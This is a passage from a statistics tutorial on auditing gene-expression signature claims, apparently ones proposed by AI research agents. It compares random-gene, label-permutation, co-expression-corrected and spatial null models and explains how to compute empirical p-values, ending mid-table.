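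To test the subtype explanation, Shimoni used an algorithm to cluster each dataset's patients by overall gene expression, then repeated the analysis within each cluster. Of 106 clusters from datasets with an excess or a deficit, 65 no longer had one. But associations are harder to detect in smaller groups, and 32 random groups of the same sizes also lost theirs. So perhaps half of the change was due to grouping similar patients rather than to the groups' smaller size. In breast cancer, the share of significant random sets fell from 21% to between 2% and 10% within clusters.

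Glioma offers more recent evidence. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, found that 8,906 of 17,544 genes were individually associated with survival. They built a 20-gene signature, which reached a concordance index of 0.80 in a separate group of patients. Much of that came from telling known kinds of glioma apart. Among tumours without a mutation in the *IDH* genes, which have a worse prognosis, the index was only 0.63, and among tumours of the highest grade it was 0.61. (It held up at 0.79 among tumours with the mutation.)

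In *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers*, Maghsoudi, Aghdam and Eslahchi (2023) tried to remove the bias by adjusting for a set of genes tailored to each cancer instead of the proliferation index. Their algorithm starts from 50 random genes and splits the patients as before. If survival differs between the halves, it finds the 50 genes whose expression differs most between them and splits the patients again using those genes, repeating until the genes stop changing. After 6,000 random starts, Maghsoudi and colleagues took the genes that had appeared most often and adjusted the data for them. This eliminated the excess in 8 of Shimoni's 17 cancers and reduced it in the others. In pooled glioma, for example, the share of significant random sets fell from 99% to about 25%.

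This method uses survival to choose the genes and then checks, in the same patients, whether adjusting for them weakens the association with survival, so some reduction is almost guaranteed. Maghsoudi and colleagues also conclude that their genes are "truly causal", which this kind of adjustment can't show. In an audit, removing the background could also erase a real effect. A signature that predicts relapse because its genes do speed up cell division would look worthless after an adjustment for proliferation.

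### Each dataset has its own baseline

An auditor can leave the bias in the data and measure it. The auditor has to measure it in the dataset behind the claim, because results from other datasets are a poor guide, even within one cancer. In *A Simple but Highly Effective Approach to Evaluate the Prognostic Performance*, Starmans, Fung and colleagues (2011) scored batches of 10,000 random signatures in six datasets, three of them on breast cancer. They used the AUC, which is similar to the concordance index but considers only whether patients died, not when. They counted a signature as predictive if its AUC was at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. The share of random signatures that counted as predictive ranged from 1% to about 40%.

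Sample size explains part of this range. When Starmans and colleagues split one dataset into smaller ones, many more random signatures passed, because small samples produce extreme values by chance. In a lung cancer dataset with 24 patients, the best of 10,000 random ten-gene signatures had an AUC of 0.94.

How unusual a signature's AUC is depends on how random signatures perform in the same cohort. A published wound-healing signature had an AUC of 0.69 in the NKI patients and 0.60 in another breast cancer cohort. Random signatures varied more widely in the NKI data, and compared with random signatures of the same size, the lower AUC was the more unusual result (p = 0.001, versus 0.018 in the NKI data).

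*Re-evaluation of publicly available gene-expression databases using machine-learning* (Tschodu, Lippoldt and colleagues, 2023) compared random 20-gene signatures with a published 26-gene signature in eight breast cancer datasets and found similar variation. In four datasets, more than 60% of the random signatures did better than the published one, while in three others fewer than 22% did. The average across all eight datasets was 44%. Published signatures as a group still tended to score higher than random ones, but their advantage was much smaller than their p-values suggest.

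### Direction and replication

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, dispute the conclusions of Venet and colleagues because real signatures have to meet two requirements that the random ones did not. First, researchers state in advance whether a high score on a real signature means a good or a bad prognosis, whereas Venet and colleagues counted an association in either direction. Second, a real signature should work in several independent cohorts, and the laughter, mouse and skin signatures had been tested in only one.

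The mouse signature had split the NKI cohort into two halves, one with 2.4 times the other's risk of death. When Liu and colleagues tested it on other patients, the ratio was about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 in three analyses, so the signature had almost no predictive value. Their own 17-gene signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd against 1,000 random signatures in each analysis.

Fixing the direction of the association in advance reduces the number of random successes, but many remain. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would halve the number, and halve it again for signatures that combine genes expected to rise with genes expected to fall. Halving a 77% success rate twice leaves 19%, compared with the 2.5% of signatures that would reach p < 0.05 in the stated direction without any real association.

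Replication is the more serious requirement, but the test of the mouse signature is weaker than it looks because all the new patients had HER2-positive tumours, a subtype that makes up about a fifth of breast cancers. Proliferation predicts outcome mainly in tumours with the oestrogen receptor, which about half of HER2-positive tumours lack. Studying one subtype also removes the differences between subtypes that random genes reflect. The mouse signature could have failed in these patients and still have worked in another mixed cohort like the NKI one.

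Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparisons in a second mixed cohort, with 380 patients in the overall survival analysis. In this cohort, 52% of the signatures in the public collection predicted overall survival, down from 67% in the first. The share of published breast cancer signatures that beat 95% of random ones also fell, from about 40% to 29%. The hazard ratios of the 47 signatures correlated at 0.97 or more between the cohorts. Published signatures therefore replicated very well, but most were still no better than random genes. Proliferation can explain both results because it predicts survival in both cohorts.

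This does not show that any particular random signature predicts outcome twice. Shimoni came closer by dividing each dataset into random halves and testing the same random sets in both. By chance alone, 0.25% of the sets would be significant in both halves.

| Tumour type | Significant in an average half | Significant in both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma (pooled) | 99% | 98% |
| Bladder cancer | 28% | 12% |
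| Liver cancer | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer | 13% | 3% |

Random sets thus replicate far more often than expected by chance, but outside glioma and a few other cancers, most sets that pass in one half of a cohort fail in the other. The test is also lenient, because Shimoni did not check whether the association with outcome had the same direction in both halves. Both halves also came from the same cohort, so they shared any quirks in how laboratories had processed the samples.

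The glioma study by Yasar and colleagues meets both demands. They drew 1,000 random sets of 20 genes from the 200 genes most strongly associated with survival in 404 Chinese patients. They fitted a survival model to each set in those patients, then applied the models to 664 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas without changing any gene's direction or weight. In the new patients, 99% of the random sets had a concordance index above 0.75, and 15% did at least as well as the signature that Yasar and colleagues had built. Both figures would be lower for sets drawn from the whole genome. Even so, the results show that a signature can keep its direction and replicate on another continent, yet be no better than a random choice from a list of prognostic genes.

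The objection is partly right, because replication protects well against luck. Starmans and colleagues found that far fewer random signatures passed when they had to pass in two datasets. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of more than 5 million random signatures, 1,138 held up in three cohorts and none held up in a fourth. Replication protects much less against a variable such as proliferation, which is present in every cohort. Liu and colleagues seem to accept this, since their guidelines for new signatures include both a comparison with 1,000 random ones and success in several cohorts.

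With enough data, an auditor can combine the two requirements in one test. *Nuclear factor, erythroid 2-like 2-associated molecular signature predicts lung cancer survival* does this for a 50-gene signature. The test statistic sums the signed strength of the signature's association with survival across three validation cohorts, and the null distribution comes from 1,000 random 50-gene signatures scored the same way. The signature outperformed nearly all of them, with a p-value of 0.001 for overall survival and below 0.001 for recurrence-free survival.

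## Choosing the null model

The signature in the six-patient example had a p-value of 0.028 when the auditor rearranged the outcomes and 0.36 when they drew random genes. The p-values differ because the two procedures define chance differently. An auditor therefore has to choose a *null model*, a rule for generating data, genes or signatures for which the claim is false, and this choice can determine whether the claim passes.

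### Two null hypotheses

In *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) distinguish two null hypotheses for a set of genes. They define both for *differential expression*, a difference in a gene's average expression between two groups of samples, but the definitions work for any outcome.

- The *self-contained null hypothesis* is that no gene in the set is associated with the outcome.
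- The *competitive null hypothesis* is that the genes in the set are associated with the outcome at most as often as the genes outside it.

If the self-contained hypothesis is true, so is the competitive one, because a set with no associated genes cannot have a higher proportion of them than the other genes do. But the competitive hypothesis can be true when the self-contained one is false. In the breast cancer cohort where 26% of single genes predicted survival, this would be the case for a set in which 26% of the genes did so. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, define the competitive hypothesis by the average effect size, which is closer to what a signature score measures than the number of associated genes is.

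*Label permutation* tests the self-contained hypothesis. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the patients and leaves the expression table unchanged, so the genes keep their correlations with one another but lose any link to the outcome. *Gene sampling*, which draws other genes as in a random-signature audit, is the usual test of the competitive hypothesis.

Both procedures depend on *exchangeability*. The proposed item and the random draws are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis, swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. For label permutation, this means that any patient could equally well have had any other patient's outcome. That fails if, for example, one hospital treats sicker patients and also processes its own samples. In that case, the auditor should shuffle outcomes only within each hospital. Goeman and Bühlmann warn that simple label permutation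 is also unsuitable for time series. For gene sampling, the agent's set has to be exchangeable with a random set. That would be true if the agent had picked genes at random, but agents usually pick related genes.

### Passing one test and failing the other

An auditor who runs both tests can get four results.

| | Beats random genes | Does not beat random genes |
|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled outcomes | The genes are associated with the outcome, and more strongly than most. The agent's claim about these particular genes passes, although they may not cause anything. | The genes are associated with the outcome, but so are many others. The signature may still predict relapse, but the agent's reason for singling out these genes has no support. |
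| Does not beat shuffled outcomes | The genes stand out from the others, but their association with the outcome could be luck in these patients. The claim needs more samples. | These data give no reason to believe the claim. |

Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, simulated a case in which gene sets are significant compared with shuffled sample labels but not compared with random genes. They generated expression data for 1,000 genes in 50 samples, divided the genes into 50 sets of 20, and raised the expression of ten genes in every set in the treated samples. All 50 sets looked significant compared with shuffled labels, but none stood out from sets of randomly chosen genes. Both results are correct because the treatment affected every set, and none more than the others.

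Conversely, a signature can beat random genes but not shuffled outcomes when random signatures do unusually badly. In Shimoni's prostate cancer data, only 1% of random gene sets passed a test that 5% should pass by chance. A signature could beat 96% of random sets in those patients even though shuffled outcomes would often produce an association at least as strong.

A claim such as "these genes predict relapse because they control DNA repair" needs to pass both the label permutation test and the random-gene test. Label permutation is enough for "this score predicts relapse", and the score is not flawed if random genes predict relapse better.

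### New patients or new genes

Goeman and Bühlmann strongly advise against gene sampling. A p-value describes hypothetical repetitions of a study. Biologists repeat a study by recruiting new patients and measuring the same genes, and label permutation matches this. Gene sampling assumes a repetition with the same patients and new genes, which nobody would carry out.

The difference is clearest when an experiment has no replication. In 2004, developers of a gene-sampling method called iGA wrote that it could give statistically meaningful results even in that case, from a single microarray comparing two samples. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that a low p-value would show only that the genes in the set differ consistently between those two samples, not that they would differ in another pair. The iGA developers' reasoning would also let a researcher test a single gene without replication by treating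 it as a set of one, which Goeman and Bühlmann call "against all common sense".

The sample size also depends on the null model. In the CDO1 test, comparison with 10,000 random genes establishes CDO1's rank in the 16 cell lines quite precisely, but gives no information about its rank in other lines. An auditor can roughly estimate this uncertainty by resampling the cell lines with replacement and recomputing the rank each time. If CDO1 moves between the 70th and the 99th percentile, its rank depends heavily on which lines the laboratory used.

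Goeman and Bühlmann also object that common gene-sampling tests treat genes as independent. Expression levels of genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together, so 50 of them provide much less information than 50 independent measurements.

### What co-expression does to the error rate

Suppose an auditor computes one statistic for each of the *k* genes in a set, for example a standardised correlation with the outcome, and averages them. Each statistic has a variance of 1, and the average correlation between two of them is *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so it equals *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

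Var(average) = (1/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Independent genes would give 1/*k*. The factor in square brackets is the *variance inflation factor*, and it grows with the size of the set even when the correlation is small.

For 50 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The true standard error is therefore √3.45, or 1.86, times what the auditor assumes. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the average is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from its expected value, which is 1.06 true standard errors. If the average is normally distributed, the test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for other sets.

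| Average correlation | 10 genes | 50 genes | 100 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 42% | 55% |

Correlations of this size are normal among the more than 3,000 published gene sets that Wu and Smyth tested. In data from 94 breast tumours, the average correlation between all genes was 0.003, but 96% of the sets had a positive average correlation, even after adjustment for tumour subtype. The highest average across their three datasets was 0.71. Nearly half of the sets still had significant variance inflation in sorted blood stem cells from genetically identical mice, where the samples should differ very little.

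Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, found that the same gene sets were highly correlated in experiments on very different tissues and diseases. They therefore disagree with some researchers who regard co-expression within a set as a sign that a finding makes biological sense. A set co-expressed nearly everywhere provides little evidence about a particular experiment.

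The formula applies to tests that average one statistic per gene. In the six-patient audit, the auditor averaged the expression values first, then computed a single concordance index from the resulting score. Co-expression makes such a score vary more between patients, but the extra variation alone does not change how the score ranks them, so the inflation factor does not apply directly.

A test can also produce too many false positives when random signatures resemble one another. Suppose that no gene is related to the outcome, that the scores of random signatures correlate with one another at *c*, and that the agent's signature is unrelated to all of them. The random signatures' results then cluster together, with a variance proportional to 1 − *c*, while the gap between the agent's result and the center of the cluster has a variance proportional to 1 + *c*. If *c* is 0.5, the gap's variance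 is three times that of the cluster, and a two-sided 5% test gives a false positive about 26% of the time. For example, a coherent set of immune genes could look remarkable in a dataset where random signatures mostly measure proliferation, even if neither immunity nor proliferation affects the outcome.

### Three corrections for co-expression

Wu and Smyth's method, Camera, puts the inflation factor into the test. It estimates *r* from the set itself, after subtracting the average of each experimental group so that a real difference between groups does not count as correlation. It then compares the genes inside and outside the set using a statistic that *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes as

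*t* = *δ* / (*s* √(VIF/*k* + 1/(*p* − *k*))).

Here *δ* is the difference between the average statistic inside the set and the average outside it, *s* is the standard deviation of the statistics, *p* is the number of genes in the dataset, and VIF is the inflation factor. Setting VIF to 1 gives an ordinary two-sample *t*-test.

Camera's correction reduces power somewhat. When the genes in a set were independent and all had slightly raised expression, Camera detected the effect in 59% of small simulated experiments and 70% of larger ones, against about 72% for uncorrected tests. Camera can still detect strong effects, even in large sets of correlated genes. One published signature of basal-like breast cancer has 580 genes with an average correlation of 0.039, which gives an inflation factor of about 24. Wu and Smyth still obtained a p-value of about one in a billion for it with Camera when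 they compared basal-like tumours with other subtypes.

An auditor who finds Camera in an agent's code should check how it sets the correlation between genes. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, a manual for the package that contains Camera, explains that estimating the correlation for each gene set controls errors rigorously. A preset correlation of 0.01 is a compromise that ranks interpretable sets higher. Wu and Smyth note in the package's documentation that later versions no longer estimate the correlation by default. If the true correlation is 0.05, a 50-gene set has an inflation factor of 3.45, but the preset allows for only 1.49. A nominal 5% test would then give false positives about 20% of the time. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* reports results for preset correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 and for estimated correlations, so readers can see how much the results depend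 on the setting.

Efron and Tibshirani's *restandardisation* combines gene sampling with label permutation. It works for statistics that Camera does not cover, such as the concordance index.

1. Compute the statistic for the agent's signature and for many random signatures of the same size.
2. Subtract the random signatures' mean from the agent's value and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Shuffle the outcomes and repeat both steps, using the same signatures and the shuffled data's own mean and standard deviation.
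4. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often the standardised value is at least as high as the one from the real data.

Shuffling the outcomes 1,000 times for each of 1,000 random signatures requires computing a million concordance indices. But if the scoring rule does not use the outcomes, the auditor has to score each patient only once per signature and then recompute the index after each shuffle.

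Efron and Tibshirani illustrated the need for restandardisation with data on 3,226 genes in 15 breast cancer samples. They drew 129 random sets of 25 genes and scored each set by the average absolute size of its genes' statistics. Label permutation alone marked 113 of the 129 as enriched. A typical gene scored 1.17 in the real data but only 0.82 after shuffling, so even an ordinary set looked unusual. Restandardisation subtracts each average from its own data, so a set that scores 1.17 in the real data ends up at zero. They concede that the method is a compromise and that examples can be constructed where it fails.

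The remaining option is to draw random sets that are about as co-expressed as the agent's. An auditor can pick a random gene, add genes that correlate with it, and keep the set if its average correlation is close to the target. The auditor can also use published gene sets of similar size and correlation. But a tumour dataset may contain only a few large groups of co-expressed genes, so thousands of these sets could be near-copies of the same programmes, such as proliferation and immune activity. The null distribution would then look much smoother than it should, given how few independent sets it rests on.

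### How often the tests err

Researchers have measured error rates both in simulations and in real data with shuffled labels.

| Data with nothing to find | Test | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sets of 100 genes, correlation 0.5 | Gene sampling, counting significant genes | 12% of sets |
| Simulated set of 100 genes, correlation 0.05 | Four gene-sampling tests, averaging statistics or ranks | 37–42% of datasets |
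| The same simulated set | Camera | About 5% of datasets |
| 202 real datasets with shuffled labels | Test that assumes independent genes | Often over 50% of shuffles |
| The same shuffled datasets | Label permutation | About 5% of shuffles |

The first row comes from Goeman and Bühlmann, the next two from Wu and Smyth, and the last two from Gatti and colleagues. All the tests used a nominal 5% level, but the rows are not directly comparable because the test statistics and the definitions of a false finding differ. Counting genes that are significant in either direction is less sensitive to co-expression than averaging signed statistics, which helps explain why the first test has a lower error rate despite the much higher correlation. Gatti and colleagues counted a shuffle as a false finding if any of the many gene sets was significant, but they had also applied a strict correction for the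 number of sets.

The gene sets that most often passed in shuffled data, where any pass is a false finding, tended to be those that passed most often in published-style analyses of the real data. A set can therefore seem well replicated across studies partly because its genes are highly correlated.

An agent that tests many sets relies on very low p-values, so the error rate at low thresholds matters more. In Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation with a correlation of 0.5, a p-value threshold of one in a million produced false findings in 1.8% of sets, about 18,000 times the intended rate.

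### Why random genes are still worth drawing

Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge that the self-contained hypothesis can be uninteresting, although they recommend using only self-contained tests and these results might support doing so. When researchers compare tumours with healthy tissue, so many genes differ that almost every set contains some of them.

Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, compared ten methods on data from a range of diseases. In their RNA-sequencing data on cancer, 34% to 79% of genes were differentially expressed, depending on the cancer. In a leukaemia dataset, two self-contained methods called every random set with more than 50 genes significant. The same methods averaged about the expected 5% error rate when Geistlinger and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the random sets were significant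 because the self-contained hypothesis was false for nearly any large set, not because the calculation was wrong.

Competitive methods also ranked disease-relevant sets higher than self-contained methods did. This is reasonable evidence in their favour, though the relevance scores came partly from how often papers mention a gene together with a disease, which gives an advantage to methods that favour well-known genes. Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, reviewed 12 benchmarks and found no method that did well in all of them. One self-contained method tended to pick large sets in one benchmark and small sets in another.

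A p-value from gene sampling is valid for the null hypothesis that someone chose the genes at random. It does not require the genes to be independent, because the auditor takes the data as fixed and varies only the choice of genes. Das, McClain and Rai (2020) therefore go too far in *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* when they call such p-values statistically invalid. However, rejecting this hypothesis may not show much. The agent did not choose at random, and its set could stand out merely because the genes are co-expressed.

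It therefore seems best to report the result of gene sampling as a description of specificity, such as "this signature ranked patients better than 97% of random signatures did in this cohort". If a signature beat only 60% of random ones, readers have good reason to doubt the agent's explanation, whatever the p-value means in theory. To claim that the signature would also stand out in new patients, the auditor needs another cohort, or at least a test that permutes the outcomes.

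### Matching random genes to the agent's genes

Purely random genes often differ from the agent's genes in ways unrelated to the claim. An auditor can remove these differences by sorting all genes into bins by some feature and replacing each of the agent's genes with a random one from the same bin.

| Feature | Why it matters | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | Averaging more genes strengthens any signal they share | The number of genes, and how many the score adds or subtracts |
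| Expression level | Noise hides the associations of weakly expressed genes | Average expression and the share of samples in which the gene is detectable |
| Variance | A gene that hardly varies cannot track an outcome well | The spread of expression across samples |
| Network degree | A gene linked to many others tends to share their associations | The number of interaction or co-expression partners |
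| Tissue | Genes specific to a cell type follow the share of that cell type in the sample | The cell types in which the gene is active |
| How well studied the gene is | Many genes became famous because they matter in disease | The number of papers about the gene |

Random gene sets need to match the tested set in size, and expression level is probably the next most important property to match. Gene length can also matter, because RNA sequencing produces more reads from long genes, which makes differences in them easier to detect. *Gene set analysis controlling for length bias in RNA-seq experiments* divided the genes in a prostate cancer dataset into four groups by length. In one group, 26.7% of genes were differentially expressed, compared with 31% to 34% in the other three. Comparing a set drawn mostly from that group with random genes of all lengths would understate how unusual the set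 is.

A test against expression-matched controls still needs to correct for co-expression. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* compared RNA from orphan genes, which have no recognisable relatives in other species, with 20 control sets matched on expression and detection. In one dataset, the 1,538 orphan transcripts had an estimated average correlation of 0.185, which gives an inflation factor of 285. They carried about as much information as five independent transcripts, and the set test was not significant even where the effect was large. That dataset was small, so the estimated correlation may be too high.

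Correcting for co-expression can reduce false positives from poor matching, but it can also remove true positives. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* examined seven datasets in which a test that assumed independent genes had found both a true gene set and a false one produced by gene length. Camera, which corrects for co-expression, removed the false set in all seven but missed the true set in two.

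Gene variance affects the correction as well as the choice of random genes. According to *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, Camera's inflation factor assumes that the genes in a set have equal variances, which is false for most sets. Standardising each gene before averaging is a simple precaution in a random-signature audit, provided that the agent's own scoring rule also standardises them.

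Tissue matters most when samples are mixtures of cells. *Mouse spatial transcriptomics implicates the thalamus and cortex in autism and schizophrenia* measured where genes linked to these conditions are active in the mouse brain. These genes tend to be active in neurons, and the share of neurons differs between brain regions. Without a correction, almost any neuronal gene set would appear most active in the regions with the most neurons. An auditor could draw the random genes from other neuronal genes, or adjust for the share of neurons in each sample.

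AI research agents may well propose famous genes more often than the data justify, because language models are trained on far more text about genes such as TP53, one of the most studied genes in cancer, than about most others. It is unclear how strong this tendency is. Famous genes also tend to have known roles in disease, so they could beat random genes even if the agent had learned nothing from the dataset. Comparing the agent's genes with random genes that have a similar number of publications tests whether the agent did more than name well-known genes.

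### When matching removes the effect

An auditor should match random genes to the gene being tested on features that could produce the result even if the claim were false, but not on features that are part of the claim. Suppose an agent claims that a gene predicts resistance to radiation because it is a hub that coordinates many other genes. Random genes with as many partners would share the property that supposedly makes this gene important. If the gene doesn't outperform them, the claim could still be true, because the agent never said the gene was better than other hubs.

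Matching on other features can also remove part of what the claim is about. Co-expression is a nuisance variable if the claim is that certain genes are unusually associated with relapse, but it is part of the claim if the agent says that they form a coordinated programme whose activity drives relapse. Matching on tissue would undermine a test of the claim that a disease acts mainly through neurons. If a treatment raises a gene's expression, matching on expression after treatment removes some of the treatment's effect, so the auditor should match on expression before treatment.

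Matching on too many features leaves too few genes for comparison. With 15,000 genes, four features and five bins per feature, there are 625 combinations, or about 24 genes in each. The gene the AI agent chose is one of those 24, so even if it ranks above all the others, its empirical p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or 0.042. In practice, genes are spread unevenly across the combinations, so an unusual gene may have hardly any matches.

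A workable approach is to pick one main null model before looking at the results and to report others alongside it. For example, if a signature beats unmatched random genes but not random genes with the same expression level, its apparent advantage may be due to expression level.

### One brain map, four p-values

Brain studies show how much the choice of null model can change a test's result. The Allen Human Brain Atlas contains gene-expression measurements from many places in donated human brains. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* describes how researchers correlate these measurements with brain scans of living people to find genes that may underlie, for example, a pattern of tissue loss in a disease. The samples in these analyses are brain regions, and neighbouring regions tend to resemble each other in both gene expression and scans.

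In an invented example, an agent claims that a set of 50 genes is most active where a disease thins the cortex. Across 180 regions, these genes' correlations with the map of thinning average 0.09. Correlations for single genes in the atlas have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the 50 genes have an average co-expression of 0.05.

| Null model | Standard deviation of the average | Two-sided p-value |
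|---|---|---|
| Shuffled brain regions | 0.020 | 0.000005 |
| Random sets of 50 genes | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Random sets with the same co-expression | 0.066 | 0.17 |
| Random maps as smooth as the real one | 0.079 | 0.26 |

Shuffling the regions gives by far the lowest p-value because it scatters neighbouring regions across the brain, producing rough maps that hardly any gene's activity resembles. Real thinning and real gene activity both change gradually across the cortex, so the regions are not exchangeable and two unrelated maps can easily agree by chance. The last row assumes that the map is so smooth that its 180 regions contain only as much information as 12 independent ones. On the same data, the claim looks nearly certain under the first null model and unsupported under the last.

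Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, found this problem in real atlases of the mouse and human brain. When they tested standard gene categories against random brain maps using the standard method, false associations were on average more than 500 times as frequent as they should have been. Categories with higher false-positive rates were also reported as significant more often in published papers, which suggests that some of these results reflect the choice of null model rather than the biology of the brain.

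The better null model keeps the genes and replaces the disease map. *Grey matter atrophy signatures and their genetic associations*, a study of Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis, does this with software from Fulcher's group, comparing each gene category with 1,000 permuted maps that preserve the similarity between neighbouring regions. The genes' co-expression stays the same because the genes do, so the auditor does not have to estimate it. This null model tests whether the genes match the disease map better than they match other smooth maps, but not whether they match it better than other genes do. An agent that claims both also needs to pass a test against other genes.

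### Empirical nulls and negative controls

In 2004, before he developed restandardisation with Tibshirani, Bradley Efron proposed an *empirical null* for studies that test thousands of genes at once. He suggested fitting a normal curve to the central bulk of the observed statistics, assuming that most genes have no real association with the outcome. Researchers then judge the extreme genes against this curve instead of the textbook normal curve, which has a standard deviation of 1.

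In the breast cancer data with 15 samples, the genes' statistics had a standard deviation of 1.43. A gene with a value of 3 has a p-value of 0.003 on the standard normal curve. If 1.43 is roughly the spread of the unassociated genes, the p-value is 0.036, which is too weak to stand out among 3,226 genes. *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?* (2009) gives unobserved differences between the two groups of subjects as one possible cause of the extra spread. Label permutation does not reproduce spread from this cause, because shuffling the labels mixes the two groups.

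A random-gene null includes genes with real effects, whereas an empirical null is fitted to the bulk of unassociated genes. Suppose that 10% of genes are truly associated with relapse and that the agent's gene has a stronger association than 92% of all genes. It fails to beat 95% of random genes because many of the genes above it have real effects too, but an empirical null could still identify it as a real association. This works only if most genes are unassociated. In tumours where most genes partly follow proliferation, the fitted null includes that background, and a gene has to exceed it to stand out.

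*Negative controls* are genes, treatments or outcomes for which researchers have good reason to believe no effect exists. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed a way to use them to calibrate p-values in studies of medicines. They run the same analysis on many pairs of a drug and a disease that have no causal connection. If the estimated effects are mostly above zero, or more spread out than sampling error allows, the analysis is biased. The researchers then compare each new result with the distribution of these estimates instead of the textbook null distribution.

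Some random genes may affect the outcome, so they are not negative controls. For the claim that CDO1 regulates the response to radiation, suitable controls would be genes that a laboratory had silenced without changing the response. If many of these genes correlate with the response as strongly as CDO1 does, confounding alone could explain the CDO1 result. For a relapse signature, the auditor could keep the genes and change the outcome, for instance to the laboratory that processed each sample. A signature that predicts the laboratory as well as it predicts relapse may be measuring a technical difference.

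Good controls are hard to find because they must share the proposed gene's confounders, and an auditor needs dozens of them to estimate a distribution. Experiments that silence thousands of genes one at a time could supply enough controls for some claims about cell lines, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment for relapse in patients.

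## Computing the empirical p-value

Once the auditor has chosen a null model, computing the p-value takes six steps. A *null item* is a random gene, random signature or shuffled set of outcomes that the model generates.

1. Run the analysis on the agent's genes and record the test statistic.
2. Draw one null item.
3. Run exactly the same analysis on it and record the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *m* null values.
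5. Count the null values that are at least as extreme as the agent's. Call this number *b*.
6. Report *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the agent's code picks the cut-off between high and low scores that best separates the survival curves, it has to repeat that search for every random signature. Otherwise the comparison favors the agent's signature, because only its cut-off was tuned.

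### Why the formula adds one

Under the null hypothesis, the agent's item is exchangeable with the *m* null draws, so if we sort all *m* + 1 values from most to least extreme, the agent's value is equally likely to land in any place. If *b* null values are more extreme, the agent's value is in place *b* + 1, and the probability of landing in that place or an earlier one is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, reach the same formula by another route. Let *p*∞ be the share of null values at least as extreme as the agent's if the auditor could make infinitely many draws. For a given dataset, *b* then follows a binomial distribution with *m* trials and probability *p*∞. Under the null hypothesis, *p*∞ itself is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so we average over it:

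P(*b*) = ∫₀¹ C(*m*, *b*) *p*^*b* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *b*) d*p* = 1/(*m* + 1).

Every count from 0 to *m* is equally likely, and *b* + 1 of these counts are no larger than *b*.

Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, call this proof incomplete for label permutation because shuffles reuse the same data, so they are not independent draws from a null distribution. They prove that the formula still holds if the shuffles form a *group*, meaning that undoing a shuffle, or doing one after another, always gives a shuffle from the same collection. All possible shuffles form a group, and so do all shuffles within hospitals. "Balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers of originally treated and untreated samples under each new label, do not form a group and produce too many false positives.

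Many programs report *b*/*m* instead. This is an unbiased estimate of *p*∞, but using it as a p-value produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, *b*/*m* is significant when *b* is 0 or 1. Those are two of 21 equally likely counts, so the error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), only *b* = 0 is significant, and the error rate is 4.8%.

The problem is worse when an agent tests many genes. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene is related to the outcome, each has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that no shuffle gives a statistic as extreme as the observed one, so about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero. These 30 remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

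### How many draws are enough

The formula is valid for any number of draws *m*, but a small number gives an imprecise p-value. The standard error of an empirical p-value, called the *Monte Carlo error*, is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), where *p* is the value that infinitely many draws would give. At *p* = 0.05, this error is 0.007 with 1,000 draws and 0.002 with 10,000.

Random variation in the draws can change the result of a test. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, consider a dataset whose true p-value is 0.06. With 1,000 draws, the reported value falls below 0.05 in about 7.8% of runs. The empirical p-value formula keeps the error rate at 5% on average over many datasets, but it doesn't guarantee the right result for any one dataset. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* presents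 an algorithm that keeps drawing until the risk of landing on the wrong side of the threshold is below a chosen limit, although it may never stop if the true p-value equals the threshold. An auditor who dislikes a result could eventually get a different one by rerunning the program with new random numbers, so the number of draws and the random seed belong in the plan.

The smallest p-value that *m* draws can produce is 1/(*m* + 1), so no result can meet a threshold below that value. Estimating a p-value near the threshold takes far more draws than the minimum needed to reach it.

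| Threshold | Fewest draws that can reach it | Draws for a standard error of 10% of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
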